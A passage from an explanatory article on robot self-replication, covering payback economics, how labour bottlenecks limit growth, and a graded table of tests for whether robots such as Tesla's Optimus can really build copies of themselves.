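A simpler hand might avoid some of Tesla's difficulties, but it would still have to last. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. Its owner would profit only if the robot lasted longer than that.

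Some jobs may also be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers, because people could move to that task from the other 19. This assumes that they can learn the job and are willing to do it. A 20-fold increase is just over four doublings, after which growth would slow to the pace of the human workforce unless someone automated the last task. On a planet with no people, copying would stop immediately if robots could not do an essential task.

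### Tests for real progress

Tesla's production targets are a poor test of self-replication, since people and conventional machines could make 20,000 robots a week without Optimus. The tests below are more useful because they measure what the robots contribute. They go from the weak reading to the strong one.

| Test | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Robots do some of the work of making robots | Met by industrial arms |
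| 2. A robot assembles a working copy from a few ready-made modules | Met by the four-cube Cornell robot |
| 3. A humanoid assembles a working humanoid from supplied parts, with no human help | No public demonstration |
| 4. The copy does the same, for at least three generations | No public demonstration with humanoids |
| 5. Robots make most of their parts from metal, plastic and supplied chips, then assemble them | Not met, though RepRap prints its plastic parts |
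| 6. Robots run and repair the whole production line for a year without people | No public demonstration |
| 7. Robots make several generations, and each copy needs fewer outside inputs than the last | No public demonstration |
| 8. Robots make several generations from ore and sunlight, with no deliveries | No public demonstration |

Tesla could attempt the third test as soon as Optimus can handle its own parts. The company would have to publish the parts list, record every human intervention, counting remote control as human labour, and let outsiders check that the new robot works as well as the old one.

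The seventh test needs more than one measure. Suppose the first generation requires 1,000 supplied parts and 40 hours of human work per robot, and the third requires 500 parts and 10 hours. A supplier could have halved the number of parts by joining them in pairs before delivery. To rule this out, the company should also report the cost of the supplied parts, the processes used to make them and the hours that suppliers spent on assembly. In a real reduction, the robots would have taken over some of the work.
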